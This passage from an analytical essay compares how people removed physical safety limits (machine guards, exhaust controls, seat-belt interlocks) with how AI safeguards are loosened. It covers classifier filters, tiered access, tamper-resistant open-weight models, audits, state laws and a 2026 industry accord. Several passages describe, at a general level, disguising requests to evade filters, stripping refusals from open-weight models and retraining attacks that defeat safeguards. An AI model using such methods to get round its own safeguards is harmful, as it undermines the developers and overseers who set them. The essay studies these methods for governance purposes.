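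Drivers said that the belts were uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. One driver in five also reported a fault in the interlock, most often that the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt, and about half of those were still driving with the fault. Such an interlock is a nuisance even to people who always wear a belt. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that in a much later test of a device that locked the gearshift instead, all 16 regular belt users set it off at first because they tried to put the car into gear before buckling up.

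The government had some warning of this from a test of an interlock in rental cars before the rule took effect. Belt use was 56%, not significantly better than the 49–51% with buzzers alone, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. That is close to the share of 1974 owners who later reported a defeated interlock, which suggests that a cheap survey can predict removal. Observing drivers in rental cars alone would have missed the problem, because people are less likely to tamper with a car that belongs to someone else.

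Before the end of 1974, Congress prohibited the regulators from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers. From 1975, new cars needed only a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. In a study of rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

Congress thereby ended a limit that was still somewhat effective. Seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%, according to the National Academies. If people with and without belts had equally serious crashes, raising belt use from 28% to 51% would have prevented about 12% of front-seat deaths, even though a third of owners had defeated the interlock. But this estimate relies on the 51% rate, and belt use was still falling when Congress acted.

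### How belt use rose later

Overall belt use fell to about 20% in the later 1970s. Automotive Fleet reported at the time that people had disconnected many of the remaining interlocks. Belt use rose again after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. A federal decision that year gave carmakers a strong reason to support such laws, because regulators might drop a requirement for automatic protection, such as airbags, if the laws covered enough of the population. The industry then lobbied heavily for them.

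Enforcement made a considerable difference. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the other states, nearly all of which let police issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. Belt use was about six percentage points higher in states with fines and court costs of at least $30 than in states with smaller ones. The states differed in other ways too, but intensive ticketing campaigns also raised belt use over time. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, gives national rates of about 71% in 2000 and 85% in 2010.

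These laws achieved more than the interlock had, although drivers could still physically go without a belt. The laws benefited as belts became more comfortable and the public came to believe in them. Drivers may also have disliked the way the interlock worked more than the idea of an interlock. In the later test, about 80% of participants found the gearshift version acceptable, but only 32% were in favour of one that stopped the engine from starting. The ban on requiring such technology was still in force in 2004, when the National Academies noted that US belt use was well below the 90–95% in Canada, Australia and several European countries.

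### What the three cases have in common

| | Cost of keeping the limit | Who suffers the harm | Why removal was hard to detect or punish | Estimated removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards | A blocked view and slower work | The operator and colleagues | Operators could undo it in minutes, and managers often tolerated it | 37% of devices, in respondents' opinion |
| Exhaust controls | Maintenance, fuel and power | Everyone who breathes the air | The warning light stayed off, and owners were numerous | 15% of trucks from 2003 or later, over 11 years |
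| Seat-belt interlock | Discomfort and delay on every trip | Mostly the person without a belt | No state required people to wear belts | 33% of cars, within about a year |

In each case, the person who could remove the limit had to put up with its drawbacks every working day or every trip, while the harm it prevented was either rare or affected strangers. Similarly, coding assistants' permission prompts are a small nuisance many times a day, while the serious mistakes they are meant to prevent are rare.

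Making people bear the harm does not seem to be enough to stop them from removing a limit. A truck owner who removes exhaust controls breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution, so the share *s* of the harm that falls on the owner is close to zero. But an operator who defeats a guard may lose a hand, and an unbelted driver may die. They bore most of the harm, and many removed the limit anyway. The operators' low danger ratings suggest that some underestimated the risk, which has the same effect in the earlier quantilizer calculation as bearing only a small share of the harm. Others may have understood the risk and still preferred comfort or speed.

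The three rates should not be averaged or used to forecast removal rates for other limits. Researchers measured these cases because people already suspected a problem, so limits that nobody bothers to remove are missing. The rates also cover very different lengths of time. If owners had removed exhaust controls as quickly as they disconnected interlocks, far more than 15% of trucks would have lost them within 11 years. Effort probably explains part of the difference, since unplugging a sensor is free and takes a moment, while removing a truck's controls means buying software and taking out parts of the exhaust system.

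### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Mechanical limits have to be removed one machine at a time, but software can make removal much faster. Exhaust controls are an intermediate case, because one person's business could supply a quarter of a million trucks, but each truck still needed its own unlocked tune and usually some work with a wrench. Copies of an altered open-weight model are free, so the number of people who know how to remove a limit is a poor guide to how many will use a system without it.

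Removals are also easier to reverse and to count when a company runs the AI model on its own servers. Once drivers had unplugged their interlocks, they could only be reconnected one car at a time. EPA needed about five years of investigations to collect the evidence for its estimate. *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* (Davenport, 2020) attributes the length of the investigations partly to the fact that no single company was behind the tampering.

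The larger difference is that a handful of companies decide which limits the most capable AI models have, whereas hundreds of thousands of owners made separate decisions about their trucks. A removal rate describes the owners' decisions reasonably well, but no survey of truck owners or factory workers can predict whether the largest AI company will drop a limit. If it does, most users may lose that limit at once.

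According to EPA, the diesel engine maker Cummins also installed illegal defeat devices on more than 600,000 RAM pickups, more trucks than the agency attributed to tampering by owners and repair shops over 11 years. Because a single company was responsible, the government could make it pay a record penalty and require it to repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years. Doing the same with half a million separate owners would have been impractical.

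## What makes a limit hold

The US government could make Cummins repair its trucks because it knew which company had installed the devices and had a law to enforce. Limits on AI models rarely have that kind of backing. A limit is more likely to last if its owner gives up little by keeping it, if it is hard to remove, if outsiders can check it, or if competitors have to keep it too. Each of these conditions helps against only some kinds of removal.

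### Cheaper filters

A company has less commercial reason to loosen a limit that uses little computing and seldom annoys customers. Anthropic's filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best evidence that engineers can build such a limit.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version of a filter in which one classifier checked each request and another checked each answer. Running the model with the filter took 23.7% more computing than running the model alone. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

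Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then redesigned the filter in three steps:

1. **Reading both sides together.** A single classifier reads each answer alongside the request that led to it, which makes code words and scattered fragments harder to hide. This used about 50% more computing than the old filter.
2. **Checking in two stages.** A small classifier checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. The small one costs a third as much to run, so the pair costs 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the better one on everything. The small classifier can afford to be oversuspicious because it never refuses anything itself.
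3. **Reusing the model's own work.** A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, does the first check at almost no cost. It also helps with the second.

| Filter | Extra computing | Refusals on real traffic | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, 2025 | 24% | 0.38% | 18.7 |
| Reading both sides together | About 36% | Not reported | 8.9 |
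| Two stages | About 7% | Not reported | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | About 1% | 0.05% | Lowest of the four |

Only the first figure for extra computing is a direct measurement. The others come from multiplying it by the published ratios, and they are rough because the filters guarded different models. A serious breach is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The breach rates are also uncertain because testers found only 13 breaches of the old design, two of the next design and five of the two-stage version. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no tester found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

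A company would gain almost nothing by removing a filter that adds about 1% to its computing and refuses one request in 2,000, but this filter covered a narrow subject. Fable 5's filters, which Anthropic released five months later, covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity, and diverted requests in up to 5% of sessions. The narrower filter would interrupt only about 1% of sessions, even if each session contained 20 requests.

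Broad filters can also lower performance on unrelated work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score by five percentage points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo adds that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that takes over when a filter fires. The replacement can therefore be easier to attack than the original model.

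More precise filters make a limit easier to keep because they block fewer harmless requests, but this approach fails when models become dangerous in new areas faster than engineers can refine the filters. The company then has to choose between a filter that blocks many harmless requests and one that lets more dangerous requests through.

### Different limits for different customers

A company can also exempt the customers who lose most from a limit while keeping it for everyone else. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through one of two verification programmes. Both versions cost the same, so a customer can't get looser safeguards by paying more.

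The looser tier has grown. Anthropic limited the first version of Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Help Net Security reports that by November, business customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. These customers can use the stronger model for this defensive work but don't have unrestricted access to it.

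Access to the stronger model helps people who defend software. In a test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, so Mythos missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities. Without a separate tier, Anthropic would have to deny defenders this help or loosen the filters for everybody.

Tiers depend on the company's checks on who can use the looser model. Someone who steals an approved organisation's password can use it, and so can a dishonest employee there. The company can also loosen the limit without changing any filter by approving more customers. If it approved ten times as many organisations, its description of Fable's safeguards would still be accurate, but a much larger share of the model's use would fall outside them. Outsiders could detect this only if they knew what share of requests goes to each tier.

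How much customers lose to a filter also depends on what they would have had without it. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the alternative for customers in June was Opus 4.8 for every request, not an unfiltered Mythos, so they were better off being sent back to Opus only 5% of the time. This is convincing if Anthropic would have withheld the unfiltered model, and it had already kept an earlier Mythos from the public for months. But a company could say the same about any restriction, and the argument gets weaker once a rival sells an equally capable model with fewer filters.

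### Safety methods that improve performance

Some safety methods might need no protection from removal because they make a system work better. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for such methods, since competition would force every developer to adopt them.

The essay's main example is training on human preferences, which made chatbots less toxic and much more useful. Even companies with little interest in safety adopted it. The essay quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that this training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat worse. It also discusses rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, and credits this method with improving both the problem-solving and the safety of OpenAI's o1, which did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance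 to misuse.

Readers raised three objections in the comments:

- **The safety part still has a cost.** Human raters reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless. If a company told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable, because users often complain about refusals.
- **The money has other uses.** A safety method may improve performance, but the company might have improved it more by spending the same money on performance directly.
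- **The average is misleading.** If nine safety methods in ten paid for themselves, the alignment tax would be the cost of the tenth.

The essay's reply was that this was partly a dispute about definitions, and that some methods improve both safety and capability by their nature, not as a side effect. The reply acknowledged that a developer would still sometimes have to choose between a little more performance and a little more safety.

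The objections are stronger on whether limits last. Companies will keep a profitable method without any encouragement, so the methods that need defending are the ones that reduce profits. Bundling a limit with profitable features also does little to protect it if someone can separate them. People do this to open-weight models when they remove the refusals and keep the helpfulness that came from the same training.

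The essay is more useful as advice about what to invent, because a developer that could make a system safe with profitable methods would need fewer limits.

### Making a limit harder to remove

Developers can also build barriers against users and outside developers who want a limit gone.

| Barrier | Whom it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model on the maker's servers | Users and outside developers | Someone steals the model or trains a copy on its answers |
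| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | People who can't supply the material themselves | A user provides it in a prompt or through further training |
| Training the model to resist alteration | People with little time, skill or computing | Someone finds a method of retraining that the maker didn't expect |

Keeping a model on the maker's servers is the strongest of these barriers. A customer who can't switch off a filter has to disguise each request, and the disguise makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The variation is worrying because someone may find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

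A company that publishes its model has to build the barrier into the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

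That result is encouraging for limits on specialised facts, which a model can't easily work out from other knowledge. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability was much less effective, because hacking relies on general programming skill.

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes by repeatedly simulating an attacker who retrains it and adjusting the model so that the attacker makes little progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of such retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined this method and another, and found that modest changes to the attacker's retraining could defeat the safeguards, so the original tests had overstated their durability.

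A claim that a safeguard resists alteration needs to specify the attacker's budget and the methods tested. The claim may not stay true, because computing gets cheaper and attackers learn, while a published model stays the same. A safeguard that holds for a year may still be worthwhile if defenders use the year to prepare.

The developer can undo any of these barriers. Anthropic changed Fable's cybersecurity filter in July, September and November, and its customers could neither stop nor speed up any of the changes. Data filtering restrains the developer a little more, because a company that regrets it has to pay for further training. But the company can do that training at any time, and it has the data, staff and computers that most attackers lack.

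### Holtman and Byrnes on cost and enforcement

A limit restrains its developer only if someone outside the company can see how it is set and respond. Koen Holtman made this point in a comment on Steven Byrnes's 2021 argument that every safety method has a dial. Byrnes had written that once a method's alignment tax was finite, the only remaining rule was that lower is better. Holtman disagreed, arguing that policymakers need dials they can force selfish developers to use, through law or through an agreement between companies or governments. They can enforce a setting only if they can detect when someone has changed it. He considered the cost to developers secondary, since some of them will complain about any rule.

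Byrnes accepted that outsiders should be able to check a dial, but argued that how much developers lose by complying still matters under enforcement, as it does with ordinary taxes. More people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, even if the same inspectors enforce both. Evading a tax means paying lawyers and risking a fine and bad publicity, which is enough to deter someone who would save 0.1%, but perhaps not someone who would save 80%.

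The two positions fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose a developer would save an amount *T* by removing a limit, the chance of detection is *p*, and detection would cost it *F* in fines and lost business. A developer who considers only money keeps the limit if

*T* < *p* × *F*.

Cheaper filters reduce *T*, Holtman's visible dials raise *p*, and laws raise *F*. If the fine *F* is $10 million and the chance of detection *p* is 10%, the developer keeps only limits that cost it less than $1 million. If *p* rises to 50%, it keeps limits that cost less than $5 million. If nobody can detect a removal, no fine deters it, and the developer keeps only limits that earn or save at least as much as they cost.

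Holtman also warned that calling safety a tax is bad rhetoric, because opponents of government action often call it a tax, while supporters call it enforcement. He agreed that very heavy enforcement would drive some people to escape it. Byrnes doubted that anyone could perfectly enforce a rule on AGI research, because people could do it in a hidden basement or a secret military base. Hiding the work is less plausible for today's largest models, which need huge data centres, but someone could alter a downloaded model in secret.

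### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of frontier models to disclose some of their safety settings.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

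New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar, but it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with this requirement.

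These laws work best against a company that secretly departs from its published framework. California's penalty for breaking the framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court. But the company still writes the promise, and it can lawfully loosen a limit if it first rewrites the framework and publishes the change. Anthropic did this voluntarily when it withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

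The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. If the chance of detection were 50%, the expected fine for one violation would be 0.1% of revenue, and the largest developers earn far more than $500 million. Several violations would bring several fines, and the publicity might do more damage than any of them. Even so, the fines alone would not deter a company from removing a limit that costs it several per cent of its sales.

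The federal government could also override the states. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) describes it as an attempt to do by executive action what Congress had failed to do by legislation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to block state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). The phrase "minimally burdensome" suggests a national standard looser than the state laws, though it could be as strict.

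### Whether an auditor would notice a loosened limit

Outsiders have already noticed the effects of a tightened limit. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity filter, many users thought Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. paddo recalls that an outside testing company traced the problem within a day to the filter, which was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A stricter filter changes how the model handles ordinary work, which anyone with an account can measure.

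A loosened filter is harder to detect, because ordinary users only notice fewer interruptions. An auditor has to test the filter with many requests that it should block. Suppose a company loosens a filter so that it catches 95% of dangerous requests instead of 99%. With 50 test requests, the looser filter has a 28% chance of missing at most one, which would be a normal result for the stricter filter. With 500 requests, it would miss about 25, compared with about five for the stricter filter, and the auditor could easily tell them apart.

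The company must not see the test requests in advance, or it could adjust the filter to catch those and little else. Evaluators now have ways to keep the requests hidden. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential test of biological risks in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers confirming that, in a similar arrangement, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

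Other limits can't be seen from outside. An auditor with an ordinary account can't tell how many of its own AI agents a company monitors, or whether it waits 14 days before using a new model for research. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 47 co-authors from the auditing organisation AVERI and elsewhere, therefore argues that credible audits depend on deep access. It defines four levels of assurance so readers can tell a brief check from a thorough investigation.

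Occasional audits can also miss changes to a limit. Anthropic changed Fable's filters at least four times between July and November, and a yearly inspection might have covered only one of those settings. A company could also tighten a limit shortly before the auditor arrived, just as factory operators could quickly put a bypassed machine guard back. An auditor can avoid both problems by examining a dated record of every change to the settings, provided that the company can't edit the record.

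An auditor also needs a standard to compare the setting with. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. If a company lowers its target from 99% to 95% and then meets it, an auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong. Secret standards cause a similar problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August 2026 the federal government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary review of frontier models but kept its rules private. The reviewers may be strict, but the public can't tell whether they have become less strict.

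An auditor could probably detect a loosened filter by running enough hidden tests, and a loosened internal limit by examining the company's records. The Illinois law will help if its audits include both the tests and the records. An audit that only checks whether the company followed its own procedures would miss any loosening those procedures allowed.

### One rule for every company

A company may loosen a limit because it expects its rivals to loosen theirs, even when its settings are visible. A rule that applies to all of them gives it less reason to do so. In Gan's model of three racing companies, none can get ahead once all three have to keep the same pace.

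Gan also tested limits on speed that were milder than the one that maximises joint profits. The table compares the chance of catastrophe when one company keeps to a limit and when all three do. With no limit, the chance is 75%.

| Share of computing allowed for capability research | Risk if one company complies | Risk if all three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

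Governments are unlikely to accept the strictest of these limits, which would delay the companies by more than four years. But even under a milder rule that could delay them by at most a year, the best common pace would lower the risk to 47%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumed starting risk, so the comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single figure.

The rule has to be enforceable. In the model, a company that agreed to the common pace would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. The company would gain even more by speeding up secretly, because the others would not respond. A common rule therefore needs the same inspections as a rule for one company, and the inspectors also have to convince every company that its rivals are complying.

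Rivals that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which normally forbids companies from restricting output together. Gan notes that US authorities judge some joint standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He thinks it is reasonable to treat agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but his model does not show that exempting such safety or research agreements would be harmless.

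### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The closest thing to a common rule in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of protection:

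1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the Accord creates no legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did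 not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

The signatories have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Most of the Accord had therefore not yet been put into practice as of early December.

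Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. It could still reduce risk by making the companies put more effort into safety. But if all three companies in the model raised the share of computing they use for safety research from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the model allows. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If they made the same safety effort but kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4%.

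The Accord may do more for limits on released products, which Gan's model leaves out. If all six companies kept comparable filters against help with weapons, a customer refused by one would gain little by moving to another, so each company would lose fewer sales by keeping its filter. That would require the standards due in January to specify how strict the filters must be, but the Accord only asks for controls that work as intended. Companies that have not signed could also attract customers who want fewer limits. The Accord does not require the six companies to publish their audit results, so outsiders may not learn whether one of them has fallen short.

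At the signing, Trump described the contest with China in a way that would make a common rule harder to keep. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. In Gan's model, if an early lead matters twice as much for winning the prize, companies put nearly all their computing into capability research and the risk rises to 81%. If the lead matters half as much, the risk falls to 49%. Leaders could therefore reduce the pressure to remove limits, even without an agreement, by persuading companies that coming second would be tolerable.

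No equivalent agreement binds American and Chinese developers. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September officials from the two countries discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The system was not yet operating in mid-November, when the two sides were planning further talks on warnings and on sharing ways to test advanced systems. Shared tests would be a start, since neither government could rely on a common limit without a way to check whether the other country's companies were keeping it.
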